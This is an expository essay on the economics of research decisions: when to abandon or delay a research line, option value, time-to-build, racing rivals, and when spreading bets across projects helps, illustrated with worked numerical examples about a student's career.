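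Wu also shows that if hard problems are slow to solve but not impossible, the solver never stops thinking of new approaches, even if she would have refused the problem had she known it was hard. Suppose she works on five approaches for so long that she becomes convinced all five are flawed. A flawed approach fails on easy and hard problems alike, so these failures are almost no evidence of difficulty. Her belief about the difficulty therefore moves back towards where it began, when a new approach was worth looking for.

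The argument fails if hard problems are impossible to solve. Even valid approaches then fail forever, and each failure permanently raises the probability that the problem is impossible, so the solver eventually stops adding approaches. The student's search for a single cause that may not exist is closer to this case. Wu's solver also loses nothing by working and gains nothing by giving up, whereas the student forgoes an ordinary result every year she continues. She may therefore be right to leave a problem that the solver would never abandon.

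A researcher may return to an old approach without having learned anything new about how hard the problem is. Wu notes that this can happen even when she already knows the difficulty, if approaches differ in promise and she tried the best ones first. Researchers can also stay with an approach too long without being obstinate or swayed by sunk costs. In Wu's model of an investor and an entrepreneur, the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach because the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of thinking up new ones but receives only part of the reward.

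### Guesses in place of known numbers

All these rules need numbers that a researcher seldom has. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, as in the theory behind it, the players know every number and are unsure only whether the risky arm is good. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) allows for gradual evidence as well as sudden payments, but its players also know all the rates. An unsolved question has no earlier successes from which to estimate λ.

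A researcher who doesn't know the rate can spread her belief over several. Suppose the student gives her line a 30% chance of being sound and, if it is sound, thinks rates of one breakthrough per 3 years and one per 30 years equally likely. After ten years without a breakthrough, her belief that the line is sound should fall to 14%, with 95% of that on the slow rate. With V at 200 ordinary results, she should leave after about 13 years, compared with 10 if she knew the rate was fast and 27 if she knew it was slow. She should conclude both that the line is less likely to be sound and that, if it is sound, its rate is probably slow. An obstinate researcher lowers his estimate of λ as the years pass but keeps his belief that the line is sound at 30%.

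Wu extends the main result to approaches whose rates come from an unknown distribution, provided that a solver who knew the problem was hard would want to spend longer on each approach. There, the expected rate on any one approach still falls as failures accumulate. But if a group needs ten years to build an instrument before it can discover anything, ten years without a result are no evidence, and belief should stay at 30%. Looking one step ahead would then wrongly lead the group not to start, because the first year has no chance of success. Discounting matters here too, since the costs come long before the reward.

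The prior may be only a guess, and an error in it matters more when the rate is low. On the fast line, with V at 200, a prior of 20% means persisting for about 8 years and a prior of 50% for about 13. On the slow line, the same priors mean 10 years and 52, and someone with a prior below 15% should never begin. Two careful researchers who disagree about the slow line could follow the same rule all their lives without seeing enough evidence to agree. The guess about V also matters more on the slow line. Doubling it from 200 to 400 lengthens persistence from 10 years to 12 on the fast line and from 27 to 50 on the slow one.

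Success may also be hard to recognise. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, a bad arm can also produce successes, only less often. If unsound lines produced apparent breakthroughs a third as often as sound ones, one such result would raise the student's belief that her line is sound from 30% to 56% instead of to certainty. Ten years without one would lower it to 26% instead of 23%, because sound and unsound lines would differ less in how often they produce nothing.

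Success on some questions can't be observed. A philosopher might find the right account of moral obligation and have no way to recognise it. Sound and unsound lines of research then look the same, so unless some milestone provides evidence, belief that a line is sound stays at the prior however long the work goes on. There can still be a time to stop, because the chance that the breakthrough lies ahead shrinks every year. If an unrecognised success on the slow line is worth 200 ordinary results, the work stops being worthwhile after about 21 years. The philosopher still puts the chance that the line is sound at 30%, but if it is sound, there is by then an even chance that the breakthrough has already happened.

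## Waiting or committing when a choice cannot be undone

A researcher can use the stopping rule to decide when to leave a research bet, but not when to begin one. The student could spend ten years at the first laboratory, which produces results every year, and then join the search for a single cause. If she could undo a hasty choice and recover the years, she would have little reason to wait. Because she can't, economists would ask what she might learn by waiting.

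### The value of keeping a choice open

A choice is irreversible if nobody can recover what it used up. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but if the government waits, it can still build next year. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin.

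The option value of waiting is the gain from delaying an irreversible commitment until the chooser knows more. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year introduced this argument into environmental economics. In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, but an irreversible act can still be justified if the reduced benefits exceed the costs.

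Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* compares an opportunity to invest with a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares this idea with option value in environmental economics and points out that in both, waiting has value only because the chooser expects to learn something by doing so.

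McDonald and Siegel calculated how large the margin should be. In their model, a firm can pay a fixed cost F at any time for a project whose value V drifts up and down at random. The firm should wait until V reaches a threshold C, where

C/F = ε/(ε − 1)

and ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε² + (α − ½σ²)ε = r. Here α is the expected yearly growth of V, σ² is the variance of its yearly growth rate and r is the interest rate. If α is zero and the variance equals the interest rate, the equation reduces to ε² − ε − 2 = 0. Then ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. With an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.04, which is typical of the stock market, the ratio is about 2.6. If the firm expects V to fall by 5% a year, waiting is expensive, and with a variance of 0.02 the ratio is only 1.2.

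McDonald and Siegel's finding that benefits should be twice the cost assumes that the firm can see the project's current value at every moment while it waits. Research rarely meets this assumption. A researcher who stays away from a line of research for ten years may know no more about its worth than when they started waiting.

### A bet that can start this year or next

Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays either 3 or nothing, with equal probability. A payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. Committing now is worth ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

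The researcher could instead wait a year. Let q be the chance that the truth emerges in the meantime without any work on her part. If it does, she pays the cost only when the payoff is 3, so the bet is worth ½ × (3 − 1) = 1 on average. If it doesn't, she faces the same choice as before, worth 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5] = 0.45 + 0.45q.

Waiting is worth more than 0.5 only if q exceeds 1/9. When q is zero, waiting is worth 0.45, so she loses 0.05 and gains nothing. The commitment is just as irreversible as before and its payoff just as uncertain, but she no longer has a reason to wait.

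Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, names the two parts of the sum. The 0.45 is the simple option value, the value of being able to commit next year instead of never, assuming no new information. The 0.45q is the quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's term for the value of learning while the choice is still open. The researcher should commit now if the bet's present value exceeds their sum.

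The same calculation works for any bet that costs 1 and is worth taking now. If p is its chance of success, N its present value and δ the discount factor, waiting is better when

q > (1 − δ)N / (δ(1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the value lost by waiting a year. The bottom is the most that news could save, which is the cost of a bet that was going to fail. Good news saves nothing, because the researcher would have committed anyway. A bigger prize can therefore weaken the case for waiting. If the payoff in the example were more than 11 instead of 3, she should commit at once even if she were certain to learn the truth within a year. Waiting makes more sense for long shots. A bet that pays 150 with a chance of 1 in 100 has the same present value as the original example, 0.5, but it usually fails, so news would usually save the cost. Waiting is then better if q exceeds only 5.6%.

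Being able to undo part of the choice also weakens the case for waiting. If a researcher who learns after a year that her bet was bad can recover half of the cost, the critical value of q doubles, from 1/9 to 2/9. If she can recover more than eight ninths, waiting is never better. A researcher who changes subject keeps some of her skills, although studies of careers have found a measurable penalty for moving.

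### News that only the work produces

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, which happens whether or not anyone makes the commitment, from dependent learning, which happens only if someone does. Oil exploration off the California coast involves dependent learning, because nobody knows whether a field holds enough oil to be worth extracting until someone drills an exploratory well. If the commitment is the only source of information, they write, this "strengthens the case for some development", though how much depends on how quickly further drilling stops being informative. They thought independent learning was more common in their own area of research. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

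Like an exploratory well, research work often reveals whether a bet will pay off. Suppose the bet that costs 1 can begin with a year-long pilot that costs 0.2 and reveals whether the payoff will be 3. She then spends the other 0.8 only if it will. The pilot is worth 0.9 × ½ × (3 − 0.8) − 0.2 = 0.79, compared with 0.5 for committing everything now. If she waits a year and no free news arrives, she can still run the pilot then, so waiting is worth 0.9 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.79], where q is the chance that free news arrives during the year. That is more than 0.79 only if q exceeds about 42%. A pilot can also make a losing bet worth starting. If the chance of the payoff were 30%, committing everything now would lose 0.1 on average, but the pilot would be worth 0.39.

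These figures hold only if the pilot settles the question. If it has only a 10% chance of settling it, the pilot is worth 0.47, slightly less than committing everything at once, because it delays any reward by a year and usually leaves the question open. The student's slow line of research resembles this weak pilot, since ten years of work without a result should lower her belief only from 30% to 23%.

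The same method applies to the student's choice. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 200 ordinary results and her yearly discount factor is 0.97. Starting the slow line now and following the stopping rule is worth about 9 ordinary results more than never starting. If she does ordinary work for ten years first and learns nothing about the slow line, that gain falls to about 6.6. If she were certain to learn after ten years whether the line was sound, she would join only a sound line, and waiting would be worth about 16.8. Waiting is therefore better if her chance of learning this is above roughly 23%.

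If she valued a late breakthrough as much as an early one, she would lose nothing by waiting ten years, because the 27 years that the stopping rule allows would still fit into the last 30 years of her career. Any chance of news during the wait would then justify spending it on ordinary work. Whether she should wait depends on how much she prefers an early breakthrough and on how likely someone else is to settle the question. That likelihood is close to zero if the other people who could settle it are also waiting.

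### When the payoff comes long after the commitment

In the cases discussed so far, the payoff comes soon after the commitment. Economists call the delay between them an investment lag or "time to build", and they disagree about whether it should make an investor more cautious.

A late payoff is worth less than an early one. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, study a firm that pays the whole cost at the start and earns nothing until the project is finished. If the discount rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate of demand, a lag of 25 years means the firm should wait until demand is e^(0.03 × 25), or about 2.1, times the level that would justify investing with no lag. Jeon and Nishihara also show that uncertainty about the length of the lag always favours starting earlier. If the lag is equally likely to be 10 or 40 years,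 the average is still 25, but the multiple falls to about 1.9. Because discounting shrinks distant payoffs, finishing 15 years early adds more value than finishing 15 years late removes.

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) accounts for the option value of waiting. In its model, a firm needs $6 million to build a factory and can spend at most $1 million a year. It can pause and resume without cost, but it can't recover what it has spent. In the main example, the firm shouldn't start until a finished factory would be worth $11.02 million, about twice the $5.65 million present value of the spending. If it could build the factory instantly, the threshold would be $8.6 million.

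Most of that increase comes from the wait for the finished factory. The firm misses six years of earnings while building, and when Majd and Pindyck subtract these, the threshold falls to $7.69 million. That is 1.36 times the present value of the spending, compared with 1.43 times for instant building. In this example, time to build raises the required value of the finished project but not the extra margin for uncertainty.

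Majd and Pindyck's firm should become less cautious as the work proceeds. With $3 million left to spend, it should continue if the finished factory would be worth at least $5.21 million, less than half the value needed to justify starting. As with the stopping rule, past spending matters only through what it has changed. A half-finished instrument can be worth completing even if it would not be worth starting from scratch now.

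However, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that more uncertainty about demand can hasten investment when a project takes long enough to finish. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of their model and found that uncertainty discourages investment in short projects. In long projects, some uncertainty encourages investment but a great deal discourages it, and the range in which uncertainty encourages investment widens as projects take longer.

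Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electricity company that has to meet uncertain demand. When a power station takes one year to build, uncertainty delays the decision to start. When construction takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect and can bring the decision slightly forward. They also proved that, if there is no discounting and construction takes long enough, the company should follow the same plan it would follow if it knew future demand.

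Majd and Pindyck model a lag as a limit on yearly spending, so the firm can decide before each instalment whether to hold back, whereas Bar-Ilan and Strange model it as a fixed period that begins with the decision to invest. A firm that waits for demand to rise before starting will miss the first years of high demand, while a firm that started early can abandon the project if demand falls. Jeon and Nishihara explain that the option to abandon limits losses and so strengthens the incentive to begin.

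Suppose a research group is considering an instrument that takes ten years to build. In ten years the group will also learn whether the question the instrument serves has an answer, even if it builds nothing. The finished instrument is worth 3 if there is an answer and nothing if there isn't, and the two are equally likely. The total cost is 1 and the yearly discount factor is 0.97.

| How the group pays | Value of starting now | Value of waiting ten years for the news |
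|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 at the start, 0.8 on completion if the news is good | 0.61 | 0.52 |

If the group has to pay everything at the start, it should wait. If it can pay most of the cost later and drop the project on bad news, it should start now, so that the instrument is ready when the news arrives instead of ten years later.

The timing of the cost also explains why some models find that a lag by itself leads to earlier investment. In Delaney (2022), *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, the payoff grows during the lag, but the investor pays the cost only when the payoff arrives. If the payoff grows by 2% a year, a 25-year lag lowers the threshold for investing by 39%. Delaney finds that this effect can reverse if the investor doesn't know the odds and plans for the worst case.

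A researcher's situation is closer to the first row of the table in that she spends years on the work long before anyone can judge the result, but closer to the second in that she can stop halfway and save the remaining years. A long lag is therefore a reason to start early only if most of the work comes late and the news that would make her stop comes before it. If the same 25 years of work must be done before anyone knows anything, being able to stop is of little use.

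### Being overtaken by rivals

Waiting is also riskier if someone else might make the discovery first. In the bet that costs 1, suppose the truth is certain to emerge within a year, so that waiting is worth 0.9 with no rivals. If there is a chance h that a rival makes the discovery during that year, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − h), and committing now is better once h exceeds 4/9. If the truth has only an even chance of emerging, that threshold falls to about a quarter.

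McDonald and Siegel's model allows for a similar risk. If the opportunity might vanish at any moment, the model adds the yearly chance of losing it to the interest rate. With an interest rate of 2%, a variance of 0.02 and no expected growth, a 3% yearly chance of loss lowers the ratio of benefits to cost required to invest from 2 to 1.56.

In a race, the rival's decision to move depends on what the researcher does. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, analyse two investors who would each gain by being first. Both would prefer to wait until the project looked better, but each has a reason to move just before the other. The first therefore invests as soon as leading is worth as much as following, which is earlier than would be best for the two combined. Mason and Weeds conclude that fear of being overtaken reduces the option value of waiting and can eliminate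 it.

They also find that greater uncertainty can make the first investor move sooner. In their 2005 version, this happens when the second investor's arrival benefits the first and uncertainty is not too great. A research pioneer might benefit this way when later groups adopt her method and make her early work more valuable.

A feedback lag changes the race, because a rival may already have done the decisive work without anyone knowing it. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) illustrates this with the search for planets around other stars. A doctoral student choosing a subject in the early 1980s faced the risks that such planets couldn't be found and that another team was about to find one. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate, a decade without a discovery had lowered hopes but also discouraged competitors. Queloz and his supervisor Michel Mayor announced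 the first such planet in 1995 and shared in the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics.

In the model of Klein and colleagues, investors choose one after another how much to put into a line of research that may or may not be sound. Results arrive after a fixed lag, and only the first success pays. Without a lag, everyone invests fully until their shared belief that the line is sound falls to a cutoff, and then investment stops for good. With a long lag, investment falls, stops for a while and then resumes. Investors stay out when too much of their predecessors' work is still awaiting results, and they return once those results have come in without a success. A later investor may therefore join even though she is more pessimistic than someone who stayed out.

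Suppose results on the student's slow line took 25 years to appear, and other people had worked on it for the past 25 years at the rate she would. If the line is sound, the chance that none of their work has already succeeded is e^(−25/30), or 43%. She gives the line a 30% chance of being sound, so the chance that it is both sound and still open to her is 13%. Rivals whose results she can see may give her a reason to hurry, but a large amount of unfinished work by others can give her a reason to choose something else, at least until the results arrive.

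### Being overtaken by better tools

Even without rivals, a researcher may have a reason to delay if tools are improving. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied this problem for spaceships. If ships keep getting faster, a later crew may overtake one that leaves now, so every crew has a reason to wait. Kennedy called this an incentive trap and calculated when a crew should leave to arrive as early as possible. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result for a star six light years away: with growth of 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the journey then takes 145 years.

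The simplest version of this "wait calculation" assumes that a journey takes T years if it begins now and that speed grows exponentially at a rate g. A crew that waits t years arrives after t + T·e^(−gt) years. It arrives earliest if it leaves when the journey would take 1/g years. Before that point, waiting another year shortens the journey by more than a year, and afterwards by less.

Suppose a research project would take 30 years with today's tools, and tools get 5% faster each year. The researcher should wait about 8 years, until the project would take 20. She would then finish in year 28 instead of year 30, and could spend the first 8 years on something else. If the project would take 100 years today, she should wait about 32 years and would finish around year 52. Waiting therefore saves much more time on very long projects than on projects that already fit into a career.

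This argument assumes that the crew cannot change ships on the way. If the researcher can adopt each new tool as it appears, she should start the 30-year project now. She would finish in about 18 years, because she would benefit from every improvement and would already have done the early work. Waiting for better tools makes sense for work tied to the equipment it started with, such as a space probe or measurements that must be made the same way for decades. It makes less sense for a theorist, who can change methods at any time.

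The growth rate is also a guess, and tools improve only if somebody works on them. Kennedy's calculation uses steady growth for the whole civilisation. In a closing passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, Kennedy argues that travellers would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough that outpaces the known growth rate, and irrational to ignore the calculation once it shows that they should leave.

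## What spreading bets can and cannot do

So far the student has had one slow line of research, which she could start, postpone or leave. She could also divide her forty years between two lines. People spread their effort this way for four reasons, and only one of them fails if a result never comes.

One reason to spread bets is a dislike of risk. Splitting a stake among several bets lowers the variance of what the researcher achieves. Markowitz's formula for that variance uses only estimates she makes before she starts, so the reduction is the same even if nobody ever learns how the bets turned out.

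Each further year spent on a line of research may also add less than the year before. Someone who cares only about the expected total should then shift years between lines until the last year on each adds the same amount to it. This too requires a forecast, but it can be done before any results arrive.

Spreading bets makes sense when a second success would be worth much less than the first. For example, if two laboratories are looking for a cure for the same disease, trying different routes can raise the chance that at least one works. This reason applies to people who enjoy gambling as much as to cautious people, and it holds even if the researchers die before anyone knows which route was right.

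Learning by comparing bets is the reason for spreading them that fails when no results come back. In the bandit problem, exploration is worthwhile only because later choices can use the results. Without results, a researcher can still choose a good mixture of bets at the start, but she can't improve it by shifting effort towards the ones that are doing well.

### One line or two

Suppose a second slow line has the same odds as the first: a 30% chance of being sound and, if it is sound, a breakthrough every 30 years on average. The two lines are independent. Working on one of them for t years succeeds with probability

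0.3 × (1 − e^(−t/30)).

The chance that at least one of two lines succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail.

| | One line | Two lines | One line, 8 years to enter | Two lines, 8 years to enter each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive years per line | 40 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Chance of success on a sound line | 73.6% | 48.7% | 65.6% | 33.0% |
| Chance of success on a line that may be unsound | 22.1% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
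| Chance of at least one success | 22.1% | 1 − 0.854² = 27.1% | 19.7% | 1 − 0.901² = 18.8% |

If entering a line takes no time, splitting raises her chance of success by five percentage points. The first twenty years on a line give her a 14.6% chance of success, but another twenty on the same line add only 7.5 points, because by then she should have lowered her estimate of the chance that it is sound from 30% to 18%. Her estimate for a fresh line is still 30%. Splitting helps only because she doesn't know which lines are sound. If she were certain that both were, her chance of success would be 73.6% either way.

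Adding more lines soon brings little further gain. Spending ten years on each of four lines gives a 29.9% chance, and no number of lines can raise it above 33%.

Now suppose she needs eight years of training on a line before her work has any chance of a breakthrough. Training for two lines would take 16 of her 40 years, and her chance of success would be 18.8%, compared with 19.7% if she concentrated on one. The two plans are equally likely to succeed when training takes about seven years per line. Four lines would leave her two productive years on each and a 7.5% chance of success.

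At eight years, the two choices are so close that the better one depends on what she wants. A hundred students who split would make 19.8 breakthroughs on average, compared with 19.7 for a hundred who concentrated, because a few of those who split would make two. Splitting is very slightly better if a second breakthrough is worth as much to her as the first, and concentrating is very slightly better if one is enough.

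None of these figures depends on her seeing a result. To measure what comparing lines would add, suppose that starting a line takes no time and that five years' work on it shows whether it is sound. She tries the first line, stays if it is sound and otherwise moves to the second. Her chance of success is then 36.6%, of which 22.1% comes from the first line and 14.5% (0.7 × 0.3 × 68.9%) from the second. Without that information, her chance is 27.1%.

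These figures assume that the two lines are independent. If both rest on the same theory, so that they are sound or unsound together, splitting with free entry gives 22.1%, the same as working on one line. At a correlation of one half, it gives 24.6%. If each line requires eight years of training, splitting between two fully correlated lines gives only 16.5%, clearly worse than concentrating on one.

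Spreading bets works better across rival lines of research. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) studies a pair of projects of which exactly one can succeed, so failure on one is evidence for the other. Suppose the student's two lines rest on competing theories and at most one can be sound, with a 30% chance for each. Splitting time between them then gives a 29.2% chance of success if neither requires training. With eight years of training, the chance is 19.8%, just above the 19.7% for a single line.

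### When rare successes dominate

Spreading bets helps much less when returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected value is 1. Someone who completes ten projects has a 90% chance of ending with nothing, and someone who completes a hundred still has a 37% chance. If each project instead had an even chance of returning 2 or nothing, its expected value would be the same, but the chance of all ten failing would be about one in a thousand.

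Statisticians often describe such payoffs with a power law, in which the chance of a payoff above x falls roughly as x^(−α). A lower α, called the tail index, means more extreme payoffs. The variance is infinite if α is below 2, and the mean is infinite too if α is 1 or below. Fama (1965), in *Portfolio Analysis in a Stable Paretian Market*, worked out when diversification still makes sense for shares whose returns have infinite variance.

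Los (2004), in *When to Put All Your Eggs in One Basket*, gives the derivation. It uses stable distributions, a family in which a sum of independent payoffs has the same shape as the payoffs themselves. A number γ, the scale, measures the width of the distribution. Cutting a bet to 1/n of its size divides γ by n. When independent bets combine, their values of γ^α add up, so the equal split has γ^α × n × (1/n)^α. Its width is therefore

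γ × n^(1/α − 1).

For the normal distribution (α = 2), this means that the average of a hundred bets has a tenth of the spread of a single bet.

| Tail index α | Width of an equal split over 4 bets | Over 100 bets | Bets needed to cut the width to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no number is enough |
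| 0.8 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no number is enough |

Los puts the tail index of the S&P 500, the main measure of American share prices, at about 1.67, so most investors still gain from spreading their bets. When the tail index is below 1, a diversified portfolio has more dispersed returns than a single bet. Ibragimov (2009) shows in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* that the usual advice to diversify holds for moderately heavy tails and reverses for extremely heavy ones.

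A wider spread hurts an insurer, because its extreme outcomes are losses. A researcher can lose no more than the years she puts in, but her gains may be enormous. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) considered payoffs that are never negative and have an infinite mean. They proved that the average of several such payoffs is more likely than a single one to exceed any given level. Diversifying is therefore worse when the payoffs are losses but better when they are gains, and they give research and development as an example of gains.

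If a bet pays at least 1 and has a 1/x chance of paying more than x, it has a 10% chance of paying more than 10. If the stake is split equally between two independent bets of this kind, the average payoff exceeds 10 whenever either pays more than 19, since the other pays at least 1. The chance of this is 10.2%, and cases in which neither pays more than 19 but the average still exceeds 10 bring the total to 11.5%. The result also covers bets that may fail outright, as research projects may. According to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), a related result holds for independent payoffs that aren't identically distributed.

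Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that such models are relevant to a finite world because they sometimes fit the data better than any others. They cite an analysis by Silverberg and Verspagen that put the tail index of returns from some technological innovations below 1. Ibragimov and Walden, in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, found that diversification can also fail when losses are bounded, provided the range is wide enough. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) contains a similar theorem for losses with a high enough cap.

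Heavy tails also make past payoffs a poor guide to the value of research. When the mean is infinite, the average of past payoffs grows without limit as results accumulate, so it never settles on a figure a researcher could use as an estimate.

### Repeating a bet does not justify it

Samuelson's colleague turned down a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would take a hundred of them. He needed only 34 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is over 99%. Samuelson nevertheless proved that these choices were inconsistent, assuming that the colleague maximises expected utility (expected value measured by what each outcome is worth to him) and would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach during the series.

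The proof begins with the last toss. Whatever happens in the first 99, the colleague would rather not take the hundredth, so 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. He had considered the chance of losing but not how much he might lose. Samuelson points out that someone who always picks the option more likely to leave them better off would also take a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

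The assumption about wealth is demanding, as Samuelson concedes in a footnote. Someone who would refuse the toss today might accept it after a few wins, and a long series could then be worth taking. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common among people who follow it. But the colleague's reason, that the law of averages makes the series safe, is still wrong. A funder who would think one bold ten-year programme too risky however large its budget can't defend a hundred of them, each at full size, by saying the successes will offset the failures.

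Dividing a stake into smaller bets lowers risk, and so does dividing each bet among more people. Samuelson explains that if an insurance company doubles both the number of ships it insures and the number of its owners, each owner's greatest possible loss stays the same and each owner's gain becomes more certain. Anyone who follows expected utility will accept a small enough share of a favourable bet, because losing a dollar then hurts hardly more than gaining one helps. A public funder divides the cost of a failed project among millions of taxpayers, so it has much less reason for caution than the scientist who spends forty years on it.

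### Whose risk counts

The risk to the scientist herself includes her income, her reputation and the feeling of having wasted her working life. It is reasonable for her to dislike that risk. But many researchers and donors say that they want to do as much good as possible, and for them there is an argument against spreading their own effort:

1. What matters is the total good, whoever brings it about.
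2. Over the range that one researcher can affect, each further unit of good is worth as much as the last.
3. Among uncertain options, the best is the one with the highest expected value.
4. One researcher's years are too few to bring noticeable diminishing returns on any line.

If all four are true, she should spend every year on the line of research where her work has the highest expected value and leave diversification to the group.

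In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) defends the use of expected value in choices that affect others. He thinks people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise the expected welfare of others, which in simple cases means giving to one charity. The post *risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues that most good causes have much closer to constant returns than an individual's spending does, since a person's second million buys far less happiness than the first.

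The premise that returns do not diminish is the weakest for the student. If she is the only person working on each line, her years on it bring steeply diminishing returns. With free entry, splitting her years between the lines then raises the expected number of breakthroughs per hundred careers from 22.1 to 29.2, whether or not she dislikes risk. If hundreds of people already work on both lines, her forty years change little on either, and the premise is nearly true.

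A group can also produce more work if each member specialises and the group as a whole diversifies. Suppose a hundred researchers with 40-year careers cover two lines, each of which takes eight years to enter. If everyone splits their career evenly between the lines, each line gets 100 × 12 = 1,200 productive years. If fifty specialise in each, each line gets 50 × 32 = 1,600. The group is equally diversified in both cases.

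But a hundred people with the same beliefs might all choose the same line of research. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, show that risk-neutral researchers duplicate one another's discoveries too often if only the winner of a race is rewarded and receives the whole social value of the discovery. The argument for spreading bets therefore depends on something that steers people towards different lines.

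### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Many people who want to do good still prefer to spread their efforts. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) use the example of Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and thinks each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the money cuts the chance that his gift does nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. They argue that this is a reason to split only if Mustafa is averse to risk in the difference he himself makes. Caring about how the world turns out, even in a risk-averse way, doesn't give him the same reason.

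Someone who cares about her own contribution, and dislikes risk in it, may choose a gamble that is worse for the world. Suppose that if she does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 in either case, so the world ends at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends at 10 or 21. Option B is better for the world, because both options give an even chance of 10, and the other outcome is 21 under B instead of 20 under A. But her own contribution is a certain 10 under A and an even chance of 0 or 21 under B, so she will choose A if she dislikes that risk enough.

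In a group, the same attitude can lead to a result that everyone agrees is worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both choose the safe one, they also save four lives but do the small harm twice.

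Two students can fall into a similar trap. Suppose exactly one of two rival theories is right, and each is equally likely to be. Only research based on the right theory can succeed, and entering either line of research takes eight years.

| | Chance that a given student succeeds | Chance that at least one student succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each student splits her career | 33.0% | 55.1% |
| Each student takes a different theory | 32.8% | 65.6% |

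A student who considers only her own chance of a breakthrough will split, because splitting raises that chance by 0.2 points, but the pair will lose more than ten points.

Greaves and colleagues claim only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, not that they are wrong. They discuss the possibility that people who hold them want a more meaningful life. That wish may matter more for someone deciding how to spend forty years than for a donor with $1,000. They also note that the trap disappears if the two people are averse to risk in what they achieve together, but it is then hard to say why the group should be those two and not everyone.

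### Odds that nobody knows

The students' odds were even by assumption. In practice, a researcher may have no good estimate of the chance that a theory is right. An ambiguity-averse person prefers bets with known probabilities. If she could win a prize by drawing a red ball, she would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, even if she has no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second.

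Suppose the student can say only that the first theory has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being right. If she spends her career on it, her chance of success is between 19.7% and 45.9%. If she splits her time, her chance is 33.0% whatever the true odds are. In one common model, an ambiguity-averse person scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected values. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst, working only on the first theory scores 27.5% and splitting scores 33.0%, so under this model she should split.

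Greaves and colleagues reply that this person is again considering only her own contribution. In their example, two people bet on opposite colours from the same unknown urn. Neither knows her own chance of winning, but one of them is certain to win, so there is no ambiguity about the total. Similarly, the two students who take different theories have a joint chance of 65.6%, whichever theory is right. Greaves and colleagues grant, however, that someone averse to ambiguity, unlike someone averse to risk in her own contribution, never has to choose an option that is plainly a worse gamble for the world.

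The reply holds only if someone else is pursuing the other theory. A researcher who works alone on a neglected question can't count on another person's bet to offset the ambiguity in hers.

### Spreading across moral and factual outlooks

Some disagreements about what is worth working on would remain even if every result came in, because they depend on values as well as facts. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of farm animals. By his rough estimates, campaigns against cages give a hen one more year of life, or the equivalent, for each cent spent, while bed nets against malaria save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as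 much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter morally.

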